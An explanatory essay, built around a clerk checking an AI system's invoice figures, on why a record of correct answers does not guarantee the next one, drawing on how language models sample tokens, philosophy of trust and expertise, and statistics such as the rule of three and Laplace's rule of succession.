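# Why an AI system's good record does not guarantee the next answer, and how to decide when to rely on it

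## The decision, and how a language model produces an answer

Companies and private users now give AI systems work that people used to do, such as reading invoices, answering customers and writing software. Most of these systems run on a language model, a program that computes how likely each possible continuation of a text is. After checking a hundred answers from such a system and finding them all correct, a user has to decide whether to act on the next one without checking it.

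A clerk uses an AI system to find the amount payable on suppliers' invoices. The clerk has checked the system's figures against a hundred invoices, and every figure matched. Each check takes a few minutes, so if the clerk keeps checking every invoice, the system saves little work. If the clerk stops checking and the next figure is wrong, the company pays the wrong amount and may not find out for months.

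A *case* is one task or question that a user gives the system, with all its input. In this example, a case is one invoice plus the instructions. A *run* is one attempt by the system at a case, so a clerk who submits the same invoice five times gets five runs of one case. The *record* consists of the past cases on which someone used the system and checked the results. An invoice that the clerk paid without checking the system's result adds nothing to the record, even if no supplier complained. Developers who test AI systems make the same distinction between case and run but use other names. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, calls a case a "task" and a run a "trial".

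### How the model writes

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, illustrate the process with the unfinished phrase "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. It goes like this:

1. The model computes a score for each token that could come next. In the example "all" scores 1.2, "the" 0.9, "your" 0.1 and "that" −0.5.
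2. A formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Each token with score $u_i$ gets the probability $e^{u_i} / \sum_j e^{u_j}$, which gives 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that".
3. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities. Jurafsky and Martin compare this to rolling a die. Here the die is loaded: it lands on "all" 44 times in 100 and on "that" 8 times.
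4. The software adds the token to the text, the model computes new probabilities from the longer text, and the process repeats until the draw lands on a token that marks the end.

Each new set of probabilities depends on the tokens already drawn, so an early draw can affect everything after it. Suppose an invoice shows 1,200 pounds before tax and 1,440 pounds with tax, and the model has written "The amount payable is 1,". It might give "440" a probability of 0.97 and "200" a probability of 0.02. Nearly every run would then produce the right figure, but about one in fifty would produce the pre-tax figure in an equally fluent sentence.

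An answer is therefore one draw from a range of possible answers. The probability of any particular answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the text before it. Microsoft's programming guide *Learn how to use reproducible output (preview)* says that, by default, asking the same question several times is likely to produce different responses. Often only the wording differs. "You owe 1,440 pounds" and "The total payable is 1,440 pounds" give the same result, and the clerk cares only about the combined probability of all answers that give the right result. How much the answers vary depends partly on the temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks tokens other than the most probable one.

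Many current models also write out intermediate steps before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes these "chains of thought" as a way for a system to break a problem into smaller pieces. The model draws these steps token by token too, so two runs on the same invoice can follow different steps and may reach different figures.

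The model's probabilities measure how likely a piece of text is to come next, which is different from how likely it is to be right. The two are related because developers train a model on enormous amounts of writing and then on examples of good responses, and in such material the true continuation is often also the likely one. But the four steps above don't include checking the answer against the invoice, whose text only influences the scores. If the model gives the wrong figure a high probability, the software will usually draw that figure.

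### What an agent adds

A chatbot returns text and a person decides what to do about it, but an agent can act. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* defines an agent as a model that directs its own processes and its own use of tools, such as email, a calendar or accounting software. It works in a loop of planning, acting, observing the result and adjusting. In Anthropic's example, an agent given photos of receipts from a business trip transcribes each one, extracts the amount and vendor, assigns a category and submits the claim through the company's system. If the system flags a hotel bill as over the nightly limit, the agent may stop and ask whether to look up the expense policy before trying again.

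Anthropic's *Building effective agents* calls a system with several steps an agent only if the model itself chooses the next step. If a programmer has fixed the order in advance, the system is a "workflow". An invoice system that always extracts the figure, compares it with the purchase order and queues the payment is a workflow.

The clerk also relies on more than a model. Anthropic counts four components in an agent: the model, the tools, the environment it runs in, and the harness, meaning the instructions and guardrails the model operates under. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) uses "harness" more broadly, for all the software and configuration through which a model receives context, uses tools, keeps track of its work and affects things outside itself. Under either definition, two agents with the same model can behave differently.

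An agent makes the decision about answer 101 harder, partly because it takes more steps and each one can go wrong. If a job needs twenty steps, each step succeeds 99 times in 100, and the agent never corrects a mistake, the whole job succeeds about 82 times in 100. The real figure could be higher, because an agent can use the results of its actions to correct mistakes, or lower, because an early mistake can spoil the input to every later step.

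The clerk also has to consider when to check. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents in use, notes that chatbots often cause harm when people act on their output, whereas agents can cause it directly. The clerk can always check a chatbot's answer before making a payment, but an agent that makes payments may have sent the money before there is an answer to check. The clerk therefore has to decide about checking before the run starts, or set the agent up to wait for approval at certain steps.

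An agent's record also depends on what was checked. An agent may finish by saying it has booked a flight, but Anthropic's guide to evals defines the outcome as whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. A record based on agents' closing messages shows only how often they reported success.

### Accuracy, consistency and reliability

Accuracy, consistency and reliability are different properties, though people often use the words interchangeably. *Accuracy* is the share of runs that are correct, averaged over cases. *Consistency* is how often repeated runs, or runs on equivalent wordings, give the same result, whether right or wrong. *Reliability* is the probability that the system does what is required on a stated kind of case over a stated amount of use.

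Suppose the clerk tries three systems on nine ordinary invoices and one credit note, which reduces what the company owes. The clerk runs each system ten times on each document.

- System A gets the nine invoices right on every run. It treats the credit note as a bill on every run.
- System B makes a mistake on one run in ten on every document, with no pattern to when.
- System C reports the pre-tax figure every time, so it is always wrong about the amount payable.

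If these rates are the true ones, the systems compare as follows.

| | Accuracy | Documents with the same result on all ten runs | Chance of no error in one pass through all ten documents | Chance of no error in one pass through the nine invoices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90% | 10 of 10 | 0% | 100% |
| System B | 90% | 0 of 10 | about 35% | about 39% |
| System C | 0% | 10 of 10 | 0% | 0% |

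A and B have the same accuracy, but the clerk should treat them very differently. Once the clerk knows that A has trouble with credit notes, a person can handle those and leave the invoices to the system. The clerk can't make a similar rule for B, because its errors could occur on any document. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the usual practice of reporting only an average success rate, because accuracy alone cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on particular tasks from one that fails equally often at random.

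System C shows that a consistent system can still be wrong. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes a consistent system as one that reaches the same result, by much the same route, whenever someone repeats a task. C fits that description perfectly. A clerk who ran each invoice three times and trusted the figure whenever all three runs agreed would catch many of B's errors, but would accept all of C's and A's error on the credit note.

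The last two columns show why a claim about reliability needs to state its conditions. A is perfectly reliable for a batch of ordinary invoices but useless for a batch with a credit note in it, where even the erratic B does better. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework from the US standards institute, follows an international standard in defining reliability as the ability to perform as required "without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". Rabanser and colleagues use the word more broadly, to cover consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure and limits on the harm failures do, all measured separately from the system's capability. By their definition, C would get a perfect score on one component of reliability without ever giving the clerk a correct figure, so it helps to ask which meaning a vendor or researcher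 intends.

### Four ways a good record can mislead

The clerk has seen a hundred correct figures out of a hundred, but that may be too few to show that the system is reliable. A system that fails on one invoice in ten would get through a hundred without an error only about once in 38,000 attempts, so the clerk can rule out a failure rate that high. A system that fails on one invoice in a hundred would do it about 37 times in 100, and its record would then look identical to that of a system that never fails. Statisticians express the remaining uncertainty as an upper confidence bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were above that bound, the observed record would have been unlikely.

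The system can also give different answers when it processes the same document twice. Suppose it handled invoice 40 correctly, and the clerk submits the invoice again after the supplier resends it. If the system gets this invoice right on 80 percent of runs, the first success was likely, but the second run still has a one in five chance of going wrong. The clerk could rely on the earlier result if the system were a conventional program that does the same thing every time.

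The next document may also be of a different kind from those the system has handled. If it has processed a hundred domestic invoices correctly, you still don't know how it will handle a credit note or a bill in a foreign currency, and another thousand domestic invoices wouldn't change that. It is hard for a person to guess which documents count as a different kind for the system. The *International AI Safety Report* calls the abilities of these systems "jagged" because they excel at some very hard tasks and fail at some basic ones. The system may therefore fail on a document that looks routine to the clerk.

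Finally, the system may have changed since the clerk built up the record. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), the company's list of updates for programmers, shows that such changes are routine. OpenAI updated the model it offers as "chat-latest" on August 6, October 7 and November 24, 2026, and it recommends other models for products in regular use. On September 25 it fixed a bug that had degraded image understanding in two models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. The fix was good for a clerk who submits scanned invoices to either model, but any record from before that date described a system that no longer existed. A new tool or a reworded instruction in the harness can also make a record out of date, even if the model stays the same.

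Aircraft engineers have long faced a version of this problem, because a manufacturer may want to reuse software that has already flown for years. Certification standards allow a good service history to replace some of the usual evidence if the applicant can justify it. In *Software Service History and Airborne Electronic Hardware Service Experience in Airborne Systems*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Mutuel, Bayle and Aime (2016) ask whether the history is sufficient, whether it is relevant to the new operating environment, and whether the product's configuration has changed. Those questions match three of the clerk's four worries. The fourth, that the system may answer the same case differently the next time, has no obvious counterpart, probably because regulators require flight-critical software to behave deterministically. Mutuel and colleagues also ask how users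 reported problems. This question applies to the clerk too, because a hundred results without a known error are much weaker evidence if nobody was in a position to notice one.

The aviation standards treat a good history as evidence with a limited scope, and the clerk can do the same. A hundred checked successes put the clerk in a far better position than someone with an untested system. For similar invoices and an unchanged system, they almost rule out a failure rate of one in ten, but not one in a hundred. Whether that is good enough for invoice 101 depends on how much a wrong payment would cost. It may well be good enough for a forty-pound stationery bill but not for the annual rent.

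## What trust in a tool rests on, and what trust in an expert rests on

People use a pocket calculator without first checking it a hundred times, and a company may rely on a new accountant after a few weeks, before she has seen every kind of document she will handle. Both have short records, so the trust must rest on something else. The clerk should ask what else supports trust in the AI system before working out what a hundred correct invoices prove.

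Trust in a calculator rests on its mechanism. A calculator uses the same procedure for every sum, so a defect in the procedure spoils a large share of sums. For example, a calculator that never carries from the units column gets 45 percent of random sums wrong, because 45 of the hundred possible pairs of final digits add up to ten or more. It would pass a test of ten random sums only about once in 400 attempts. The user can learn so much from ten tests because they already know that untried sums go through the same procedure.

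Simple mechanisms also fail, usually at the edge of the range their designers had in mind. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) discusses the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket on Flight 501. Its guidance software included modules that had worked properly in Ariane 4. One of them converted the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, a format that holds no number above 32,767. Ariane 5 flew differently, so the value was too large for the format, and the rocket broke up about 37 seconds after launch. The modules' good record did not prevent the failure, but knowledge of how they worked could have. Durán notes that formal verification, a mathematical check of the program, would have caught the error before launch.

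Nobody can inspect how an accountant's mind works, but her employer trusts her because she has studied the rules and understands why a credit note differs from an invoice. She also usually notices when a document is beyond her, a colleague reviews her work, and she may lose her job over a bad mistake. If she has handled fifty domestic invoices well and then meets her first credit note, the employer expects her to get it right or ask.

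### Trust and mere reliance

Philosophers distinguish trusting someone from merely relying on them. Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) defines trust as reliance on another person's good will. Her example of mere reliance is Immanuel Kant, whose neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he wouldn't have let them down, because they were relying on his habits and not on his good will toward them. People often do both. A customer may rely on a shopkeeper's concern for profit to keep poisoned food off the shelves, and also trust him to want his customers unharmed.

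The clerk relies on the invoice system roughly as Kant's neighbours relied on his daily walk to tell the time. A hundred correct figures are evidence of a habit. An accountant has habits too, but if she also wishes the company well, her goodwill helps in situations nobody planned for. Suppose an invoice shows the right amount, but the supplier's bank account changed last week. Even if her instructions cover only the amount, she would probably mention the change. A language model might mention it too, if its training made that likely, but the clerk can find out only by trying it.

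Baier adds that trusting someone usually means giving them discretion over something you care about. People can misuse that discretion with the best intentions, as in her example of a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better purple and starts painting it. She thinks normal people can pick up the cues that show where their responsibility ends. An AI agent that pays invoices also has discretion, and a record of correct figures doesn't show whether it picks up such cues. Whoever sets it up would do well to write the limits down or, better, to withhold the permissions that would let it cross them.

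The clerk can trust, in Baier's full sense, the people who build and sell the system. If they replace the model without warning, they have let the clerk down.

Philosophers also disagree about whether the same thing justifies believing an instrument and believing a person. Ernest Sosa holds that a thermometer and a witness both deserve belief insofar as they are reliable. One reply is that reliability can't be the whole explanation for people, because we can take attitudes toward them that make no sense toward thermometers, such as holding them to their word. Goldberg also defends a difference in *Epistemic extendedness, testimony, and the epistemology of instrument-based belief*. He argues that when you believe what someone tells you, the process that produced your belief extends into that person. Gerken explains in *Critical Study of Goldberg's Relying on Others* that, on this view, judging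 how reliably you formed the belief means looking at the speaker's thinking as well as your own. Goldberg denies that the process extends this way when a belief comes from a mere mechanism such as a clock.

Freiman (2023) considers treating conversational AI as an instrument or as a human speaker, and rejects both. The usual account of instruments is about reading indicators, like a needle on a dial, whereas a chatbot produces sentences. An account built around human speakers doesn't obviously fit a program either. The practical danger is that a chatbot's sentences look like testimony. "The total payable is 1,440 pounds" sounds like it comes from someone who has looked at the invoice and would stand by the figure. But the clerk's evidence is more like that of someone who has compared a new gauge's readings with the true values a hundred times.

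### How an outsider can judge an expert

Someone who can't do accounts can still judge accountants to some extent. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson could reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He defines an expert as someone who has many true beliefs about a field and the skill to apply them to new questions. By that definition, calling someone an expert includes a prediction that they can handle questions outside their record.

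Goldman lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and similar appraisals, signs of bias, and track records. He thinks track records may be the best of these. But a layperson who can't answer the questions seemingly can't judge the answers either. Goldman's solution is that many answers become easy to check later. Few people today can say whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone standing in Santa Fe that day will know. In the same way, the owner of a broken air conditioner can't name the repair but can tell whether it worked. Lucky guesses are also unlikely when there are thousands of possible answers, as there are with invoices. Nobody gets a hundred amounts right to the penny by luck, so the clerk can be sure that the system has a real skill, though how far that skill extends is a separate question.

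The other kinds of evidence are weaker, and some are easy to fake. An outsider can rarely follow an expert's argument but may notice that one side keeps producing rebuttals that the other can't answer. A quick, smooth reply may also suggest mastery, though Goldman warns that a coached witness can give one without knowing much. On bias, he cites a comparison of published cancer drug studies in which 38 percent of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. That gap is a reason for buyers to be cautious about a vendor's tests of its own product.

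Agreement needs more care. Goldman shows with a little probability theory that a second expert's support may be worth nothing. Suppose an accountant signs 98 percent of correct tax returns and lets 20 percent of wrong ones through. Her signature is then 4.9 times as likely on a correct return as on a wrong one. If a colleague signs too, the combined strength of the evidence is

$$\frac{P(\text{she signs}\mid\text{correct})}{P(\text{she signs}\mid\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(\text{colleague signs}\mid\text{she signs, correct})}{P(\text{colleague signs}\mid\text{she signs, wrong})}$$

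If a colleague signs every return the expert has signed, the second fraction is 1 and the evidence stays at 4.9. If the colleague instead reworks each return, signs 98 percent of the correct ones and catches 70 percent of the errors the expert missed, the second fraction is 0.98/0.30, or about 3.3, and the two signatures together are worth about 16. A colleague's review therefore supports trust only to the extent that the colleague would have objected to a wrong answer.

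Goldman calls his conclusion mixed because a juror, for example, cannot look up the expert witnesses' track records. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) raises stronger doubts about whether such methods reliably give a layperson a better-justified judgment. The clerk's position is easier than the juror's because someone can check an invoice.

Psychologists have a more specific test. Daniel Kahneman spent his career documenting errors of judgment, and Gary Klein studied firefighters and other professionals whose snap decisions tend to be good. They expected to disagree about when expert intuition deserves trust. In the event, Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, settled on two conditions:

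- The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, meaning signs that really do go with particular outcomes.
- The expert must have had enough practice to learn those cues, with quick and clear feedback.

According to Kahneman and Klein, an expert's intuition can be trusted only if the situation offers reliable cues and the expert has had a chance to learn them. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit met both conditions. They could spot infants with life-threatening infections before the blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't say how. Interviewers later identified the cues they were using, some of which were missing from the medical literature. Long-term political forecasters fail the first condition. In Philip Tetlock's research, highly educated specialists did no better at these forecasts than untrained newspaper readers, and Kahneman and Klein conclude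 that the task itself is impossible.

Feedback can also mislead. One early twentieth-century physician often had a feeling that certain patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. His record was excellent because he was infecting them himself, by examining their tongues with unwashed hands.

Even a real expert is good at only some parts of the job. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and consider it the rule. Auditors who handle hard data such as accounts receivable well, for example, may do much worse with signs of fraud. An expert's confidence is not a reliable guide to where their skill ends, because it often depends on how consistent the available information is, and weak information can be perfectly consistent. People seem to recognize their limits better in professions with standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error, such as weather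 forecasting and structural engineering, where they typically decline questions outside their competence.

### When nobody can follow the steps

Scientists faced a version of the clerk's problem before language models existed. A climate or epidemic simulation has more steps than anyone could check, and researchers still want to trust its results. The philosopher Paul Humphreys called such a process "epistemically opaque", meaning that the user doesn't know all the steps that bear on whether the result is justified.

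Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, reply with a theory they call computational reliabilism, which says that a person is justified in believing a result if a reliable computer process produced it, meaning one that tends to give true results far more often than false ones. They adapt this from Goldman's earlier work, along with his example of an espresso machine. A good cup today makes a good cup tomorrow more probable if the machine is reliable and still there, but not if an unreliable machine made it by luck. So past successes matter because they are evidence of a lasting tendency.

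Goldman's original theory doesn't require the believer to know that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek do ask for reasons, and they name four sources:

1. *Verification and validation.* Verification checks that the program correctly solves the equations it is supposed to solve. Validation compares the results with measurements of the real world.
2. *Robustness analysis.* Researchers build several different models and see which results survive. In their example, two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one of individual people and one of linked populations, agreed closely on when it would peak. They differed by 5 to 10 percent on how many people would be affected, and the researchers could trace that gap to a simplifying assumption in one of them.
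3. *A history of successes and failures* with the techniques in the program.
4. *Expert knowledge*, which they regard as rather weak by itself.

A record is only one item on this list, and Durán and Formanek warn that a method that has worked in one domain can become unreliable when moved to a completely different one.

Humphreys's objection to theories of this kind is that counting errors isn't enough. If a face-recognition program with a superb record of identifying suspects wrongly placed one innocent person at a crime scene, its success rate would barely change, but Humphreys would no longer call it reliable. Durán replies that such an error occurs when one of the supports for reliability was inadequate, incorrect or missing. On that view, the right response is to find out which support failed and revise the assessment. If the invoice system reads 1,440 pounds as 144,000, the observed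 failure rate is still only 1 in 101, but the clerk has learned that the earlier checks missed something, perhaps the way one supplier prints decimal points. Humphreys seems right that the kind of error matters. Whether to stop relying on a system after one error depends on whether anyone can find the cause, as investigators did with Ariane. Finding the cause is harder with deep learning, the family of methods behind language models. Durán quotes the computer scientist Judea Pearl's complaint that such a system is right most of the time, but when it's wrong, you can't tell whether to blame the program, the method or a change in the environment.

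In *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, Schmidt and Blatt (2026) make a different criticism. They argue that a computer process alone can't justify a belief, because a person has to read the result and decide what to make of it. They describe a rescue robot whose screen shows "door, 100%". A novice concludes that there is certainly a door, while someone who knows the software's limits takes a second look. Whether the output is part of a reliable process therefore depends on who reads it. The clerk's record likewise depends partly on the clerk. If the clerk has been rejecting blurry scans and catching odd figures, a colleague who accepts everything shouldn't expect the same results. Schmidt and Blatt also think the success rate required for a process to count as reliable should vary with the moral stakes.

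### A language model against each ground

How much of this support does a language model have?

Knowing how a model works justifies much less trust than knowing how a calculator works. Engineers know the arithmetic a model uses to compute its scores, and it is the same for every input. But the result also depends on an enormous number of values set during training, and nobody can tell from those values which documents the model will get wrong. A carrying defect in a calculator affects nearly half of all sums, but a defect in a model might affect only credit notes, or only credit notes from one supplier, and ten random tests would very likely miss it.

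Training and understanding are the most disputed. A model has processed far more text about accounting than any accountant, and it can pass exams, but an exam tests only a small part of what an accountant needs to know. Exams work for people because someone who can answer the questions usually has many of the other abilities the job requires, and examiners have long experience of how human abilities go together. They have much less experience with language models. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that models complete patterns at random according to learned probabilities, that they are not "epistemic agents", and that their judgments come about in a deeply different way from ours even when the answers look similar. Hila (2025), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, accepts that a model can transmit information reliably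 but denies that it has reflective justification, a grasp of why the information is true.

If these critics are right that models don't understand what they produce, the next figure may still be reliable, just as a thermometer can be reliable without understanding heat. But the clerk loses one reason to expect the good record to continue in new kinds of cases. An accountant who understands why tax is added to the net price can work out what happens when the supplier cancels half the order. If the clerk can't assume the model has such understanding, it needs to be tested separately on cancelled orders. Even if the critics are wrong and models do understand in some useful sense, the clerk still needs evidence that this understanding covers cancelled orders.

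The model does better on Kahneman and Klein's conditions, at least with invoices. The amount payable is on the page, and the rules for finding it are stable. Developers can also train a model on problems with known answers, which provides the clear feedback that a human trainee needs. But there may be no valid cues for anyone to learn when the subject is the price of a single stock next year or the politics of 2050, so a fluent forecast on such a subject deserves no more belief from a model than from a pundit. The two conditions are therefore useful for ruling tasks out. Meeting them shows only that a skill could develop, so the model's record is still needed as evidence that it did.

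Trust in an expert also rests on her sense of her own limits. A structural engineer who says "ask a chemical engineer" protects her client from mistakes she might make outside her field. A model's answers can also include warnings of uncertainty, and a user can measure how often those warnings coincide with errors. Until someone has measured this, the lack of a warning isn't much evidence that an answer is right. The smoothness of a reply isn't helpful evidence either. Goldman distrusted smooth replies because some people can produce them without knowing the subject, and language models produce them routinely.

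A second copy of the same model is a poor substitute for a colleague who checks the work, because it has the same training and is likely to miss some of the same things. The second fraction in the tax-return example may therefore be close to 1. A person who has the purchase order is a better check, as is a program that compares the figure with the order.

Accountability doesn't carry over from experts to AI models, because a model can't lose a licence or a client. Schmidt and Blatt think most users will have to rely on the people around the model, who can. A police officer who sends a robot into a suspected bomb laboratory can't review the work of what may be hundreds of developers. The officer needs an independent certifier to have done it, and the certifier needs standards to check the work against. A clerk at a small company is in a similar position, and should ask what the vendor tested,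 on which documents, and who pays if the figure is wrong.

A model can be tested more easily and extensively than an accountant applying for a job. The clerk can run a thousand old invoices through it over a weekend, including every credit note from the past five years, and compare the results with what the company paid. As computational reliabilism suggests, a longer and better-chosen record can make up for much of what is missing in mechanism and accountability. Choosing the record well is difficult because somebody has to decide which old cases resemble the next one.

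### What people infer from the answers they have seen

Most users try a few questions and form an impression, rather than running a thousand old invoices. To study how such impressions form, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected about 19,000 examples of people seeing what a model got right or wrong and then judging where else it might succeed. The questions covered 79 tasks from MMLU and BIG-Bench, two large collections of test questions for language models.

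People generalise consistently enough that a program could predict their inferences. The researchers called this pattern the "human generalization function" and found that the models' successes and failures often didn't follow it. Where mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them.

A made-up example shows how a stronger model can be the worse choice. Suppose a weak model gets 60 out of 100 tasks right, and those 60 are the ones that look easy. Users see it fail on hard-looking tasks, give it only the 60, and never get a wrong answer. A stronger model gets 90 right, but its ten failures are scattered among easy-looking and hard-looking tasks. Users see it solve something difficult, conclude that it can do everything, and give it all 100 tasks, so they get ten wrong answers. If a right answer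 is worth one pound and a wrong one costs $c$ pounds, the weak model earns 60 pounds and the strong one earns $90 - 10c$. The strong model is the better choice only if an error costs less than three pounds.

GPT-4 dates from 2023 and current models are far more capable, so the size of the effect in 2024 is out of date. But the mechanism depends on whether the remaining errors fall where users expect them. A stronger model makes fewer errors and also gives users more reason to stop looking for them. In the example, cutting the scattered failures from ten to two would make the strong model the better choice as long as an error cost less than nineteen pounds. Users also judge which tasks are safe to hand over from their experience with people, which is a poor guide because people and models are good at different things.

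### Human experts are inconsistent too

This comparison may seem unfair to AI systems, because employers can't see inside an accountant's head either and also have to judge the accountant by a record. Human experts' records are often poor. Kahneman and Klein report that people who judge the same case information on separate occasions often reach different conclusions.

In a 1970 study, the psychologist L. R. Goldberg (not the philosopher above) asked 29 clinicians to classify patients as psychotic or neurotic from personality test profiles. For each clinician, he fitted a simple equation that predicted the clinician's judgments from the test's eleven scales. He then tested the clinicians and their equations on new cases. The equations were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were modeled on. An equation contains no knowledge that the clinician lacks, but it applies the clinician's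 own weights the same way every time. Kahneman and Klein think the only plausible explanation is that the clinicians' judgments were inconsistent enough to seriously reduce their accuracy.

In a review of 136 studies, mostly from clinical psychology and medicine, statistical formulas beat human judges in 63, matched them in 65, and did worse in 8. In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi cites evidence that experts have much the same cognitive biases as novices, and concludes that we shouldn't assume an expert's say-so is good evidence. That seems too strong for a neonatal nurse or a structural engineer, given the conditions that Kahneman and Klein identified, but it's a fair warning about stock pickers.

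The objection is largely right. Nobody should hold an AI system to a standard of perfection that the accountant would fail. Kahneman and Klein would expect machines to outperform people at dull, highly predictable work, such as copying amounts from invoices, because people's attention lapses. But the studies they cite concern fixed formulas, which always give the same output for the same input. A language model makes random draws, so it doesn't automatically share that advantage and may be more or less consistent than a tired clerk.

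Some differences remain even if the accountant and the system make equally many mistakes. The accountant answers for hers, and she has her own reasons to speak up when something looks wrong. Her employer also knows a lot about people in general, though that knowledge has gaps. Because expertise is fractionated, an auditor who is excellent with receivables may still miss a fraud. But a profession has had generations to learn where its members tend to be weak, and it designs its exams and reviews around those weaknesses. Nobody has had that long with a language model, and the next version may have different weaknesses.

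Fifty correctly handled invoices may therefore be enough reason to give the accountant her first credit note. Before giving one to the AI system, the clerk should test the system on a few dozen old credit notes.

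## How much a run of successes proves

The clerk runs thirty old credit notes through the system and finds no mistakes. Like the hundred clean invoices, this record rules out a high failure rate but not a low one.

To find where the line falls, assume that the system fails on each case with the same probability $p$ and that the result on one case has no effect on the next. The chance of $n$ successes in a row is then $(1-p)^n$. Statisticians often draw the line at 5 percent and set aside any failure rate that would produce so clean a record less often than that. The highest rate that survives solves

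$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so $p \approx 3/n$. This is called the rule of three. After $n$ cases without a failure, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$. For thirty credit notes without a failure, the bound is about 10 percent.

| Cases without a failure | Rule of three | Exact 95% bound | Chance of this record if the system fails on 1% of cases |
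|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 25.9% | 90% |
| 100 | 3% | 2.95% | 37% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 1.19% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.30% | about 1 in 23,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.03% | practically zero |

Lowering the bound to a tenth of its value takes ten times as many error-free checks. If the clerk finds one error in a hundred invoices, the bound rises from 3 percent to 4.7 percent, and it takes nearly 60 more clean invoices to bring it back to 3 percent.

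The bound means that if the failure rate were above 3 percent, fewer than 5 in 100 such tests would have no failures. People often misread it as a 95 percent chance that the rate is below 3 percent, but to work out that chance, the clerk would also need a view about which rates were plausible before the test.

### The chance that the next case goes well

Bayesian statistics makes that earlier view explicit as a *prior*, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates before any test, and updates it with the results. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, use a uniform prior for an assessor with no other information, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely.

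After $n$ successes, each rate $p$ has a weight proportional to $(1-p)^n$, because that is how likely the record would be at that rate. Scaling the weights so that they add up to 1 gives $(n+1)(1-p)^n$. To get the chance that the next $m$ cases all succeed, average $(1-p)^m$ over those weights:

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^m\,(n+1)(1-p)^n\,dp = \frac{n+1}{n+m+1}.$$

With $m = 1$, the chance of success on the next case is $(n+1)/(n+2)$ and the chance of failure is $1/(n+2)$. This is Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession. After a hundred correct invoices, the chance of a mistake on invoice 101 is 1 in 102, or just under 1 percent. That is lower than the 3 percent from the rule of three because it is an average over the plausible error rates, while the rule of three gives a rate near the top of the plausible range.

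The formula gives the clerk a probability of 101/201, only about even odds, of getting through the next hundred invoices without an error. Likewise, a run of successes of any length gives roughly even odds of another run as long.

The uniform prior is an odd choice for a commercial product, since it makes a 90 percent failure rate as plausible as a 1 percent one. The table compares it with three others. All four are beta distributions, which have two parameters, $a$ and $b$. After $n$ successes, the chance that the next answer fails is $a/(a+b+n)$.

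| View before the test | Chance of failure on invoice 101 | Chance that the next 100 all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Every failure rate is equally likely ($a=1$, $b=1$) | 1 in 102 | 50% |
| Rates near 0 and near 100% are likelier than those between ($a=b=½$) | 1 in 202 | 71% |
| Similar systems failed on about one invoice in twenty ($a=5$, $b=95$) | 1 in 40 | 13% |
| As good as having seen 900 earlier clean invoices ($a=1$, $b=901$) | 1 in 1,002 | 91% |

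Statisticians use both of the first two priors to represent ignorance, yet the two priors give different predictions for the next hundred invoices. Even after 10,000 clean invoices, the failure rate implied by the third prior is about five times the rate implied by the first, though both are very low. If a clerk and a vendor disagree about what a clean record means, they may have started from different priors, so it is worth asking each of them what their prior is based on.

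### The limits that safety engineers ran into

Engineers worked through these problems decades ago for software whose failure could kill people. Littlewood and Wright describe the computer system that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. Its designers aimed for at most one failure in 1,000 demands (situations in which the reactor has to shut down). That was a modest target, because a simpler backup system without software stood behind it. The company that owned the reactor offered to show the regulator that the system met the target, using a simulator that could generate realistic demands. For 99 percent confidence, the system had to handle 4,603 demands without a failure, the solution to $0.999^n = 0.01$, and the plan called for 5,000.

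Even a record this long supports only a limited prediction. With the uniform prior, the chance of no failure is 99 percent over the next 46 demands, 90 percent over the next 500 and 82 percent over the next 1,000. Littlewood and Wright therefore think it would be rash to treat the failure rate as if it were 1 in 1,000 just because 99 percent sounds close to certainty.

They were mainly interested in what should happen if the system fails during the test. The engineers would fix the fault, and one proposal was to run the same test again from the beginning, with no credit for the earlier successes. But this proposal also ignores the failure as evidence that the system may be unreliable. Suppose the system fails on demand 1,000. If the assessor counts that failure and doesn't assume that the fix made the system better, the second test needs 5,635 demands without a failure. The length of the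 second test also depends on what the regulator wants to know. If the regulator wants a high chance that the system will survive a stated number of future demands, any failure makes the second test longer than the first, even a failure on the last demand of the first test.

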